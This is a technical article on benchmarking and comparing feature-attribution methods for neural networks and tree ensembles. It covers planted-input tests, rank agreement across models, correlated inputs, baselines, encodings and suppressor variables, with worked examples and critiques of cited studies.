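AGOP-IxG could be making this kind of error, because its matrix M mixes the gradient of one case with those of others. Suppose the gradient is (1, 0) in half the training cases and (1, 1) in the rest. For a case with gradient (1, 0), multiplying by M gives (1, 0.5), so the second input gets credit even though a small change in it would not affect the score. Multiplying by M can also hide a noise input that matters in one case but rarely elsewhere. Mixing gradients may make AGOP-IxG better at finding the planted inputs, but it is a reason not to use the method to find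 out what the network did in a particular case.

An ablation can settle whether the noise shares are errors. Without retraining the network, we shuffle the 15 noise inputs among the test cases as a block and measure how much the explained score changes. The shuffle creates no impossible cases, because the noise inputs are independent of the planted ones. If the score barely changes, the noise shares are errors, and if it changes a lot, they are at least partly correct. Accuracy could stay the same even when the score changes, as it would for x3 in the example above. Explaining differences between class scores would also help, because an amount added to all of them cancels out. Katakam does not report such a test.

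The change will probably be smaller than the noise shares suggest. Suppose a score is the sum of independent effects, typically 0.3 in size for each of five planted inputs and 0.1 for each of 15 noise inputs. The absolute effects add up to 1.5 for each group, so the noise share is 50%. But effects with different signs partly cancel, and the noise inputs account for only a quarter of the score's variance (15 · 0.01 = 0.15, against 5 · 0.09 = 0.45 for the planted inputs).

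### When the network fails to learn the rule

An earlier benchmark shows the opposite problem, in which the network doesn't use the planted inputs at all. *How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?* (Passemiers, Folco and colleagues, 2023) hid a few planted inputs among noise inputs, with up to 2,048 inputs in total but only 1,000 cases. In the ring task, a case is positive if its values for two inputs, plotted as a point, fall on a ring. In the XOR task, it is positive if exactly one of two inputs is above 0.5. The table shows top-k precision averaged over all the input counts tested. The last row shows the precision expected from a random ranking.

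| Method | Ring | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| Ten methods applied to a neural network | 23.5% to 26.5% | 52.3% to 54.5% |
| Impurity importance in a random forest | 100% | 54.5% |
| TreeSHAP on the same forest | 100% | 40.2% |
| Random ranking | 18% | 18% |

The ten methods include gradients, Shapley values and permutation importance, but their results are almost the same. This suggests that the network is the problem, and its accuracy confirms it. With more than 32 inputs, the network was hardly better than guessing on the ring task, so no method could have found the planted inputs by examining it. Passemiers and colleagues point out that irrelevant inputs will get high importance if a model relies on them, so it is odd that they also present the results as evidence that methods for interpreting networks are unreliable.

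The forest easily found the planted inputs in the ring, where each one is informative on its own. It did worse on XOR because greedy splitting misses inputs that matter only together.

The journal version, *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods* (2024), adds 11 real datasets, on which random forests had the best average rank. The relevant inputs in these datasets are unknown, so the researchers judged each ranking by training a random forest on its top inputs, which may favour the forest's own ranking. The networks failed on XOR with many noise inputs. The researchers attribute this to training, since networks of this kind can easily represent the rule.

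### Rebuilding the predictions from an explanation

Selbæk and Hammer propose a test that needs no planted inputs. If an explanation describes how a model uses its inputs, we should be able to reconstruct the model's predictions from that explanation. For SHAP and LIME, they sort the cases into 20 bins by an input's value and average that input's attributions in each bin to get a curve. To predict the model's output for a new case, they read the attribution off each input's curve and add these up. The score is R², the share of the variance in the model's output that these predictions reproduce.

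They also tested partial dependence and accumulated local effects (ALE). Partial dependence sets an input to a given value in every case and averages the predictions. ALE adds up the effects of small changes to avoid impossible cases. Across 13 real datasets and four types of model, the average R² was 0.80 for SHAP, 0.71 for ALE, 0.70 for partial dependence and 0.54 for LIME. LIME's curves had roughly the right shape but the wrong scale, and rescaling them raised its R² to 0.76.

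SHAP's lead depends on correlations between inputs. Selbæk and Hammer prove that if the inputs are independent, adding up partial dependence curves gives the best approximation that treats each input separately. On five artificial datasets with independent inputs, SHAP always did slightly worse than partial dependence, by 0.005 on average.

This test compares the explanation with the model, so reporting noise inputs that the model uses doesn't lower a method's result. But the test gives no credit for correctly attributing an interaction. If the score is a·b and both inputs are −1 or +1 with equal probability, the SHAP values for a average zero both when a is −1 and when a is +1. The curves are therefore flat and R² is 0, although the attributions are correct. The test can also miss errors in how an explanation divides credit between duplicate inputs. On the test classifier's data, an explanation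 that gives all the credit to x1 and none to x2 gets an R² of 1, the same as the correct one.

Selbæk and Hammer also tested whether common quality measures can detect a damaged explanation. They shuffled the values along each curve, which keeps the sizes of the effects but assigns them to the wrong input values. Faithfulness correlation, which checks whether attributions predict the effect of replacing groups of inputs, rated the intact explanation better 99.8% of the time, and their own measure did so 99.5% of the time. Infidelity, which compares attributions with the effect of small random changes, did so only 35% of the time. Measures of sparseness and complexity, which give better scores to explanations that concentrate on few inputs, did so 29% and 28% of the time, so an explanation that scores well on them is not necessarily faithful.

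### A planted test for one's own problem

1. Run each method on a small hand-set network, such as the test classifier, and compare the results with attributions worked out by hand. This catches software errors.
2. Keep the real table's columns, so that their correlations stay realistic, and replace the label with one computed from a few chosen columns. Include at least one interaction and some label noise. Add shuffled copies of several columns as noise inputs, because an unplanted real column may help the network through its correlation with a planted one.
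3. Train the same kind of network with the same settings as in the real analysis, and repeat with several random seeds. Compare its accuracy on new cases with that of the rule itself. If the network is far worse, it has not learned the rule, and the test says little about the methods.
4. Shuffle the noise inputs together and then each planted input separately, and record how much the network's score changes. This shows which inputs the network uses.
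5. Run every method with the baseline and settings planned for the real analysis, and include a random ranking. Report rank correlation, top-k precision and noise share, and judge the noise share against the result of step 4 instead of against zero.

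## How far separately trained networks and trees agree

When a dataset has no planted inputs, analysts often train a tree ensemble as well as the network and check whether both rank the inputs alike. In published comparisons, the two rankings usually agree only moderately. But two networks trained on the same data can disagree almost as much, so a mismatch with a tree is weaker evidence about a network than it may seem.

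### Rank correlations on 24 datasets

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four tree ensembles and a logistic regression on 24 tables with 4 to 856 inputs. The study keeps only the test cases to which all five models gave the same label, about 68% on average. It computes SHAP values for each of these cases and correlates the rankings of every pair of models, which makes 93,510 comparisons. A further experiment adds neural networks:

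| Models compared | Mean rank correlation | Share of comparisons below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Two tree ensembles | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Two networks | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear model and tree ensemble | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Network and tree ensemble | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Network and linear model | 0.509 | 46.9% |

On average, a network's ranking correlates with another network's at 0.55 and with a tree ensemble's at 0.51. This difference is small compared with the variation between the study's experiments, in which the correlation between linear and tree models ranged from 0.37 to 0.53. An analyst who finds a correlation of 0.5 between a network and a tree ensemble could well have found a similar correlation between that network and a second one.

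A network's ranking is unlikely to match a tree's closely if it doesn't match another network's. We can estimate how much this lowers the correlation with a standard correction for unreliable measurements. Suppose networks and trees shared one underlying ranking, and each model departed from it only by independent noise. The expected correlation between a network and a tree would then be √(0.552 · 0.717), or 0.63, and only the further drop to the observed 0.51 would need another explanation. The observed correlation is 81% of the expected one for networks and trees, 75% for networks and linear models, and 68% for linear models and trees. This comparison is rough because it treats averages over many cases and datasets as single correlations, but it suggests that networks are closer to trees than linear models are.

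All the models gave the same label to each case in these comparisons, but not necessarily similar scores. The models also differed in accuracy, with logistic regression classifying 79.2% of test cases correctly and the tree ensembles 81.8% to 82.7%. The rankings use signed SHAP values, so an input that counts strongly against the prediction ranks last instead of near the top.

### Whether the kind of model is the cause

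Thackshanaramana argues that the disagreement comes from the kind of model and that chance in training explains none of it. The main evidence is an experiment on 20 datasets in which all models used the same training cases. Two XGBoost models with different random seeds had a rank correlation of exactly 1.000 every time, while XGBoost and logistic regression averaged 0.369.

But by default, XGBoost trains each tree on all the cases and considers all the inputs, so changing the seed has no effect. The two XGBoost models were almost certainly identical, so comparing them doesn't show how far separately trained tree models agree. A fairer comparison uses different tree programs. In the main study, XGBoost's rankings had a correlation of 0.73 with those of LightGBM, another boosting program, 0.61 with those of a random forest and 0.43 with those of logistic regression. The kind of model still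 seems to matter, but the gap is 0.19 to 0.31 instead of 0.63. Chance in training clearly matters for networks, since the correlation between them was 0.55.

Part of the remaining gap may come from the explainer, since the study used TreeSHAP for trees and KernelSHAP for logistic regression. With LIME, which applies the same method to every model, pairs of tree ensembles agreed better than tree–linear pairs by 0.08 on five datasets. With SHAP, the difference was 0.26 on all 24 datasets. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's use of linear approximations.

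The paper also gives a theorem comparing trees with linear models. In a linear model, an input's SHAP value does not depend on the other inputs. A tree can represent an interaction, so its SHAP value for one input can depend on another input. If the true relationship contains an interaction, a tree and a linear model will rank the inputs differently in some cases, however much data they have. According to the proof, two tree models approach the same function as the data grows, so their rankings become identical.

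The theorem has an exception for kinds of model that can approximate the same functions. Thackshanaramana applies this exception to pairs of networks with the same architecture, but it should also cover large networks and large tree ensembles, because both can approximate practically any function. If so, the theorem predicts no lasting gap between them. The gap in the table is more likely due to limited data, limited model size and chance in training.

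The claim that tree models end up with identical rankings also fails when one input copies another. In the test classifier's data, a tree that splits on x1 and a tree that splits on x2 are equally good, no matter how many cases there are. At (1, 1, 1), their marginal SHAP values are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which have a rank correlation of −0.5. The network's values, (1, 1, 0), have a rank correlation of +0.5 with either tree's, so the network agrees better with each tree than the trees agree with each other.

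### Rank correlation against top-five overlap

Rank correlation counts every input equally, including the many that barely matter. For n inputs without ties, it equals

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between an input's positions in the two rankings. Suppose two models rank 47 inputs, and the inputs in positions 1 to 5 for one model are in positions 6 to 10 for the other, and vice versa. If the remaining 37 inputs have the same positions in both rankings, Σd² is 250 and ρ is 0.99, although the models have none of their top five inputs in common. Now suppose instead that both models have the same top five in the same order, but the other 42 inputs are in random order. The expected correlation is then only 0.29.

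In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) report both measures for a table with 47 inputs. Their models predicted whether a shipment of medical supplies travelled by air or by land and sea, using 5,964 records. They compared logistic regression, three neural networks, a random forest and gradient boosting, and applied KernelSHAP to each. To rank the inputs, they averaged the absolute SHAP values over 100 test shipments and then over 20 retrainings, each with a new split of the data.

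Different models' rankings were highly correlated, from 0.83 to 0.98. To compare the top five inputs, Balfaqih and Arief divide the number of inputs that appear in both models' lists by the number that appear in at least one. Across the 15 pairs of models, this overlap ranged from 0.11 (one input shared) to 1 (all five shared) and averaged 0.44, so a typical pair shared about three inputs. That is far more than the 0.06 or so expected by chance, but choosing a different model would still typically change two of the five main reasons.

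Retraining the same model produced the opposite pattern. The two tree ensembles had rank correlations of only 0.76 to 0.79 between retrainings, but top-five overlaps of 0.76 and 0.80, because most of the rank changes were among inputs of little importance. Logistic regression had the most stable full ranking, with a correlation of 0.92. The baseline network's top-five overlap was only 0.38. This network seems to be the smallest of the three, with two hidden units, and its accuracy also varied most, so the figure may be weak evidence about larger networks.

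The correlations of 0.83 to 0.98 compare averages over 20 retrainings, which removes much of the noise, while the figures for retraining compare single models. The two sets of figures therefore don't show that a tree ensemble agrees better with other models than with retrained versions of itself.

Logistic regression and the two smaller networks relied heavily on the destination country and the type of product. The largest network, with three layers of 64 units, relied more on quantity, price, weight and value, as the tree ensembles did. It was also the most accurate network, classifying 85.0% of test cases correctly, although the ensembles reached 86.7% and 86.8%. Perhaps quantity and price have nonlinear effects that a linear model or a very small network cannot represent. If so, a model's flexibility mattered more here than whether it was a network or a tree.

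Balfaqih and Arief also checked that the top-ranked inputs affected the models' predictions. Replacing a model's top five inputs with their averages changed the predicted probability by 18.3 percentage points, compared with 4.7 points for random inputs. Using real values instead of averages gave a similar result. The differences between the rankings are therefore unlikely to come only from errors in the SHAP values.

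In Thackshanaramana's study, 76.8% of comparisons had at least one difference in the top three inputs, but only 8.0% had no top-three input in common. These differences can matter to the people concerned. For one criminal defendant whom both models rated high-risk, XGBoost gave the most weight to prior convictions and logistic regression to age. Thackshanaramana reports a rank correlation of 0.30 here, but the correlation calculated from the paper's weights is about 0.7, even though the models' top inputs differ. An analyst should therefore report both the top-three overlap and the rank correlation, along with the overlap expected by chance.

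### How much the architecture and the task matter

*Evaluating Deep Learning Models for Multiclass Classification of LIGO Gravitational Wave Glitches* (Manoharan and Cleaver, 2026) compares XGBoost with nine kinds of network. The models classify glitches, short bursts of noise in gravitational-wave detectors, from nine inputs such as duration and peak frequency. For each kind of network, the paper computes the rank correlation with XGBoost separately for each type of glitch and takes the median.

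NODE, a network made of soft decision trees, had the highest median, at 0.72. An ordinary fully connected network came second with 0.66. Five networks with more elaborate designs, most of which use attention, had medians of 0.32 to 0.43. TabNet and DANet, which learn to select inputs as they process a case, had medians of −0.10 and −0.13, though DANet was among the most accurate models.

With only nine inputs, a single correlation is unreliable, because correlations between unrelated rankings have a standard deviation of 0.35. A median over many types of glitch is more reliable, but the types are not independent because they share one network. The attention-based networks agreed much better with each other, at about 0.6 to 0.8, than with XGBoost. This differs from Thackshanaramana's result, but Manoharan and Cleaver used integrated gradients for all the networks and TreeSHAP for XGBoost,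 which may have made the networks' rankings more similar.

Averaged over all the models, the most important inputs were the time of the glitch and its peak frequency. Manoharan and Cleaver treat these shared preferences as evidence that the models learned something physically meaningful. The time is a doubtful example, because it records when the glitch happened, not what it looked like. If some types of glitch were more common in certain weeks, every model could use the date as a shortcut.

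Lin and Fukuyama (2026), in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, compared a single tree, XGBoost and a neural network on three tasks:

| Task | Accuracy of tree, XGBoost and network | Agreement on the most important inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated data with two strong inputs out of ten | 89%, 94%, 96% | All three put the two strong inputs first |
| Images of handwritten digits | 80%, 96%, 98% | None |
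| Diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease | 92%, 93%, 91% | All three put the same input first, then differ |

In the simulated data, the signs of two inputs nearly determine the class, so an accurate model almost has to depend on both. In the images, many neighbouring pixels carry similar information and the same pen stroke can fall on different pixels, so accurate models can depend on different ones. In the Alzheimer's data, the input ranked first for both the network and the tree models is a clinical rating of dementia symptoms, which is close to the diagnosis itself. Differences further down the ranking are hard to interpret because the network could use only the 737 patients with complete records, while the tree models used all 2,422.

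### Many equally good models

Model multiplicity, or the Rashomon effect, makes differences between rankings likely. The effect also occurs among models of the same kind. In *Spectral classification of OB-type stars using tree-based ensemble methods* (2026), classifiers with very similar accuracy relied on partly different regions of a star's spectrum, although they shared a core of important inputs.

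Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, proposed measuring how much an input's importance can vary among good models. They consider all models of a given kind whose loss is within a chosen margin of the best, and find the lowest and highest permutation importance that the input has in any of them. They call this range model class reliance. Every good model relies on the input if the lowest value is well above zero, and none does if the highest is close to zero.

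In the test classifier's data, we can work out the range for all classifiers that are always right:

| What is shuffled | Lowest loss of accuracy | Highest loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 points | 50 points |
| x2 | 0 points | 50 points |
| x1 and x2 together | 50 points | 50 points |
| x3 | 0 points | 0 points |

Shuffling x1 or x2 alone creates the impossible combinations, which the classifiers may label in any way. Shuffling x3, or shuffling x1 and x2 together as pairs, creates none, so the loss is the same for every classifier that is always right. Every good classifier therefore needs at least one of x1 and x2, but classifiers may differ in which they rely on.

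If a network and a tree are both good models, their importances for an input are two points in the range that good models span. A difference between them shows that the range is at least that wide. If they agree, the range may still be wide, and a third model could disagree with both. Finding the true range requires a search over all good models, which is difficult for large networks. Training a few dozen models with different seeds and settings is easier, but the range it finds will usually be too narrow.

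*EvoXplain* (Bensmail, 2026) fitted logistic regression to a breast cancer dataset 1,000 times, varying the penalty on large weights. The models were about 96% accurate, but their SHAP importances fell into two groups. The average importances lay between the groups, where there were few models, so an average can describe a way of using the inputs that hardly any model follows. When the penalty was fixed, all the models had nearly the same importances.

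The evidence for two separate groups is weaker than it looks, because a clustering algorithm can split a continuous curve in two. The fitting procedure is deterministic, so the importances should depend only on the penalty. Yet both groups reportedly contain penalties from almost the whole range, which is hard to explain unless some runs were matched with the wrong penalties.

Thackshanaramana suggests checking single cases by training several models and averaging the rank correlations between all pairs of them. A fifth model agreed with the first four 89.2% of the time when their average was above 0.7, but only 34.1% of the time when it was below 0.5. The thresholds come from the same datasets as the results, so they may work less well elsewhere. Still, the check takes little compute and can show when an analyst shouldn't present one model's reasons as the only ones possible.

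### What networks and trees tend to learn

Networks and trees also differ systematically, because their training algorithms favour different functions. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, investigated why networks were less accurate than trees at the time. Newer networks have since caught up on many tabular datasets, but the differences the paper describes still matter for ordinary fully connected networks.

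Networks and trees differ in their sensitivity to uninformative inputs. When Grinsztajn and colleagues added such inputs, fully connected networks lost more accuracy than tree ensembles, and removing uninformative inputs narrowed the gap. A tree uses an input only if a split on it looks useful, whereas a network starts with random weights on every input, and training may not reduce the unnecessary ones to zero. This is consistent with Katakam's benchmark, where noise inputs received a large share of the networks' attribution.

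Networks and trees also respond differently to rotation, which replaces the columns of a table with weighted sums of them without losing any information. A fully connected network can undo a rotation by changing the weights of its first layer, and its random starting weights usually favour no direction, so it learns about equally well from the rotated table. A tree can test only one column at a time, so after the rotation it may need a long series of splits to do what a single split did before. When Grinsztajn and colleagues rotated their tables at random, the networks overtook the tree ensembles.

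A learning algorithm that is unaffected by rotating the inputs is at a disadvantage when the original columns are meaningful. Andrew Ng proved in 2004 that, in the worst case, the number of training cases any such algorithm needs grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs. A tree ensemble splits on individual columns, so it has an advantage when only a few of them matter.

Trees have difficulty with diagonal boundaries. Suppose a and b are independent and evenly spread between −1 and 1, and the label is positive when a + b is above 0. A single hidden unit can represent this boundary exactly, giving a and b equal weight, but a tree can only approximate it with a staircase of splits. A tree with one split can be right 75% of the time using a alone. A larger tree will use both inputs, but a small tree may make one look much more important than the other.

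Trees also represent abrupt changes more easily than networks do. Grinsztajn and colleagues found that smoothing the prediction target hurt the accuracy of tree ensembles but hardly affected networks, which suggests that the networks had not learned the target's irregular parts. If an input matters only within a narrow range of values, a tree ensemble may rely on it while a network misses it.

Networks also tend to learn easy patterns first and may then fail to learn a better one. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) tested this with patterns made of several binary inputs. Each pattern's value depends on whether an odd or even number of certain inputs equal 1, and the network must learn which inputs count. Longer patterns are harder to learn. In one experiment, five short patterns each matched the label 60% of the time, and a sixth always matched it.

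With 8,000 training cases, a fully connected network and a Transformer (a network based on attention) both fitted the training data almost perfectly. But they had trouble using the reliable pattern when it had ten or more inputs, or 14 or more if the weak patterns had only two inputs each. When there were no other patterns, both could learn a reliable pattern with as many as 16 inputs from the same number of cases. The weak patterns probably interfered with learning the reliable one, though they also added as many as 30 inputs to the data, which alone makes the task harder. With unlimited new cases, the fully connected network improved, but the Transformer often did worse.

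The inputs in the reliable pattern fully determine the label, but a correct attribution for these networks could give those inputs little credit. Paren did not test trees, but a greedy tree would have its own trouble finding such patterns. In the 16-input pattern, the label depends on eight inputs, and any seven of them reveal nothing about it. A tree would have to split on seven of the eight along one path before any split could look useful, except by chance. The networks learned this pattern perfectly from 8,000 of the 65,536 possible combinations. So a network can rely on relevant inputs that a tree trained on the same data misses, and the tree's ranking would then be the worse guide to the data.

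### Averaging models before measuring importance

An analyst who has trained several networks can compute each input's importance in every network and average the results, or average the networks' predictions first and compute importance for the combined model. Paillard and colleagues show that averaging the predictions first usually gives better estimates of how much an input contributes to the best possible prediction.

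The reason is clearest for LOCO, which compares the losses of models trained with and without an input. Both losses exceed those of the best possible predictors, and if the excess differs between them, the importance is biased. Averaging the importances of several models leaves this bias unchanged. Averaging their predictions cancels part of their individual errors and so reduces the excess. Under squared error, and apart from sampling noise,

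error of the combined model's LOCO = average error of the single models' LOCO · [r + (1 − r)/B]

where B is the number of models and r is the correlation between their predictions. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, the error falls to 55%. If the models are nearly identical, averaging hardly helps.

Paillard and colleagues tested this with networks and trees on three artificial datasets with 20 inputs. The combined models gave more accurate importances for LOCO and SAGE, and separated relevant from irrelevant inputs better. Their LOCO and SAGE rankings also varied less when the data changed. For permutation importance, the gain was barely visible, because the same model appears in both losses and most of its excess error cancels. Integrated gradients gains nothing, because the attribution of an averaged model exactly equals the average of the individual models' attributions.

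The advantage also appeared in real data. Ten boosted tree models predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 people. Combined, they explained 62% of the variance, while a single model explained 54% on average. The combined model gave clear importance to IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, two proteins whose levels fall as fat mass rises. Averaging the ten models' importances instead gave these proteins uncertainty ranges that largely overlapped with zero. In a breast cancer subtype dataset containing ten known driver genes and 40 scrambled ones, the combined models also ranked more of the known genes near the top.

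To compare what can be learned about the data from networks and from trees, it therefore makes sense to combine about ten networks into one model and about ten trees into another, then compare the two models' importances. This removes much of the disagreement due to chance in training. It is less suitable for auditing a particular network, because the combined model may use inputs that this network ignores. On the test classifier's data, for example, networks with the scores 2·x1 and 2·x2 average to x1 + x2. If a bank uses the first network, its decisions do not depend on x2, although the combined model does.

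## When agreement or disagreement misleads

Even if an analyst averages out chance in training, a network and a tree can disagree without either ranking being wrong when inputs are correlated, the measurements are mismatched, or some inputs only cancel noise. Their agreement can also be misleading if both rely on the same shortcut or the explainer is biased in the same way on both.

### Correlated inputs

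Cickovic and Serafino, in *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on a blog for Bank of England staff, tested how correlation affects importance rankings. They generated two tables, each with 50,000 rows and 50 inputs, one with independent inputs and the other with mildly correlated inputs (median absolute correlation of about 0.20). In both, the target was a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network, applied SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and permutation importance to each, and compared the resulting rankings with the order of the true weights. They repeated this 500 times.

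With independent inputs, the rankings were almost perfect. With correlated inputs, the median rank correlation with the true order typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative correlations. In many runs, one of the three most important inputs fell far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

Cickovic and Serafino score the methods against the weights that generated the data, and conclude that the methods are unreliable on realistic data. A low score can also mean that the model learned something other than those weights. For example, a forest may split often on an input with a small weight because that input correlates with several inputs that have large weights. A method that ranks this input highly is then describing the forest correctly.

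The linear regression helps to separate these explanations. With 50,000 rows, it should recover the true weights closely, unless some inputs are nearly combinations of others. Each input's permutation importance is then proportional to its squared weight times its variance, even if the inputs are correlated, as Hooker and Mentch proved. If all inputs vary equally, the ranking should be almost perfect. A drop for the linear regression would suggest a problem with the scoring, such as inputs with unequal variances, while a drop for only the other models would suggest that they learned different weights. A more direct check is to raise one input by one unit in each fitted model and see whether the prediction rises by the true weight. If it does for every input and the ranking is still wrong, the method is at fault.

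*Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues, 2025) gives a smaller example, in which the label depends only on the first of two inputs. A single tree and a random forest trained on 1,000 cases both classified every test case correctly. The table shows the importance of each input.

| Correlation between the inputs | Single tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
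| 0 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.84, 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.61, 0.39 |
| 1 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.49, 0.51 |

The forest probably uses the second input even at zero correlation because some of its trees can consider only that input at their first split. As the correlation rises, the importances from the tree and the forest differ more, although neither model makes any mistakes. Ayad and colleagues set the true importance of the second input equal to its correlation with the first. By that standard, the single tree's importances are wrong at a correlation of 1, even though they describe the tree correctly.

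An analyst should suspect this problem when the network and the tree rank different members of a correlated group near the top. The remedy is to compare the importance of whole groups. For SHAP, this means adding the signed values of the group's members in each case, then averaging the absolute values of those sums over cases. For permutation importance, it means shuffling the whole group as a block. In the test classifier, x1 and x2 together account for all the importance in both models, and the disagreement disappears.

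Cickovic and Serafino also recommend grouping, but they warn that defining the groups can become a research task. Correlations are a good start, though they miss some substitutes. For example, in the housing data from *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (2024), proximity to the ocean is useful on its own, but longitude and latitude together can replace it. *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (2024) instead measures how the gain from adding an input changes when other inputs are already in the model. If the gain falls, the inputs are substitutes. In the test classifier's data, adding x2 raises accuracy by 50 points if the model has no other inputs and by 0 if it already has x1.

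### Measurements that do not match

Suppose an analyst applies TreeSHAP to a boosted ensemble's log-odds, which is its score before the logistic function, and computes gradients of a network's probability. For a two-class network with score s and probability p,

∂p/∂x_j = p(1 − p) · ∂s/∂x_j

Within a case, the factor p(1 − p) is the same for every input, so it doesn't change the ranking. But it falls from 0.25 when the score is 0 to about 0.007 when the score is 5. A global ranking based on the network's probability therefore depends mostly on borderline cases, while the ensemble's ranking gives confident cases full weight.

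Even within a single case, the ranking of inputs by Shapley value can depend on which output is explained. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, derive formulas for a model that converts a score into a probability using the cumulative normal distribution. Let the score be u + v, where u and v are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviations of 2 and 1. If u = 1 and v = 1.4, the Shapley values for the score are 1 and 1.4, so v matters more. For the probability they are about 0.26 and 0.23, so u matters more, because u varies more than v and learning u therefore removes more of the uncertainty about the outcome.

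Signs can also differ. If we add 1 to the score and set both inputs to their means, both Shapley values are 0 for the score but about 0.14 and 0.05 for the probability. An input slightly below its mean can therefore have a negative Shapley value for the score and a positive one for the probability. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) also found that TreeSHAP ranked one model's important inputs differently for log-odds and for probability.

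Attribution methods can also disagree because they use different baselines. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) concludes that this is the main reason attribution methods for networks disagree. In one of its simulations, an input has a mean of 2 and a weight of 1. The input's attribution averages about 2 when the baseline is zero and about 0 when the baseline is the input's mean. The two sets of attributions differ only by a constant, so they are perfectly correlated across cases, but the input's rank within a case can change completely. The simulations had no correlated inputs or interactions, so they don't show how much disagreement those would add.

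Analysts can easily give the two models different baselines by accident, because they often standardise the columns for a network and leave them raw for a tree. A baseline of zero then represents an average applicant for the network, but an applicant aged zero with no income for the tree.

Using different explainers can also produce disagreement, even for a single model. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, prove that partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance agree if a model has no interactions, provided all three use the same squared scale. One of their examples returns a if b is at least 0 and c otherwise, where all the inputs are independent and evenly spread between −1 and 1. Their formulas give these importances:

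| Method | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0.083 | 0 | 0.083 |
| SHAP | 0.104 | 0.042 | 0.104 |
| Permutation importance | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

Partial dependence ignores interactions, SHAP divides each one equally among the inputs involved, and permutation importance gives each of those inputs full credit for the interaction. An analyst who used partial dependence on a network and permutation importance on a tree would get different results for b even if both models computed this same function. Laberge and colleagues suggest dividing the data into regions where the model has few interactions. Here, after a split near b = 0, the model returns only a in one region and only c in the other, and the methods agree within each region.

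The way a variable is encoded can also make a network and a tree appear to disagree. One-hot encoding replaces a category with several columns of zeros and ones. Suppose half of all patients smoke, and a network receives the columns "smoker = yes" and "smoker = no". The scores yes − no and 2·yes − 1 are the same for every real patient, but for a smoker, marginal SHAP gives the two columns (0.5, 0.5) with the first score and (1, 0) with the second. If a tree uses a single smoking column to score smokers +1 and nonsmokers −1, that column gets 1. An analyst who doesn't add up the network's columns could conclude that smoking matters less to a network using the first score than to the tree. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, also add up the columns to measure the total effect of a category such as race.

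Adding up columns doesn't help when the encoding discards information. Hwang and colleagues trained XGBoost on US census data to predict income. They then sorted ages into 12 ranges and replaced each exact age with the median of its range, without changing the model or the explainer. For one person, age fell from the most important input to the fifth, and in some other cases it moved by as many as 20 places. Merging White and Black people, or White and Asian people, into one category could reduce the importance of race to nearly zero. They warn that a lender could use such choices to hide discrimination. For a fair comparison, both models should receive the same information at the same level of detail.

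### Inputs that only cancel noise

A suppressor is an input that carries no information about the label on its own but helps a model remove noise from another input. Suppose the label is a signal of +1 or −1, the noise is also +1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. The first input is x1 = signal + noise and the second is x2 = noise. A network can learn the score x1 − x2, which equals the signal. A tree with one split can do no better than test whether x1 is above 1.

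| Signal | Noise | x1 | x2 | Network's score | Tree's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | positive |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | negative |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | negative |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | negative |

The network is always right, while the tree is wrong in the second row, so its accuracy is 75%. For the network, marginal SHAP gives x1 and x2 the values 2 and −1 in the first row, and 0 and 1 in the second. The average absolute value is 1 for both inputs. The tree uses only x1, so a reader comparing the two models might conclude that the network has learned to rely on noise.

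The disagreement comes from the tree's size. A three-level tree can separate the cases with x1 = 0 by testing x2, and it classifies every case correctly. The network needs x2, because its accuracy falls to 75% if we shuffle x2 or retrain without it.

An analyst can recognise a suppressor by training models on different sets of inputs. Here a model is right 50% of the time with only x2, 75% with only x1, and 100% with both. So x2 is no better than guessing on its own, but adds 25 percentage points of accuracy when x1 is present. A similar pattern appears when the label is whether two coin tosses differ, but the tosses are independent, while x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.71.

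Researchers disagree about whether crediting a suppressor is an error. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that a method should give an input nonzero importance only if that input is statistically associated with the target. They list gradients, integrated gradients, SHAP, LIME and permutation importance among the methods that violate this rule. Ablation tests cannot expose the violation, because removing a suppressor reduces accuracy. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025) show in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* that even simple models, such as linear models and sums of single-input curves, can make suppressors look important.

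The opposing view is that these methods correctly describe what the model does. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes an input's influence on the model's decision from its statistical relation to the target. A suppressor influences the decision but has no statistical relation to the target on its own. It does help predict the target when the other inputs are known, and Ewald and colleagues explain that conditional permutation importance measures this.

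Haufe and colleagues reply that it is unclear whether the network "uses" x2, since its output is statistically independent of x2. If the noise changes in the world, x1 and x2 change together and the score stays the same. But the score does change if only the recorded number for x2 changes. Janzing and colleagues drew this distinction between a property in the world and the number fed to the program.

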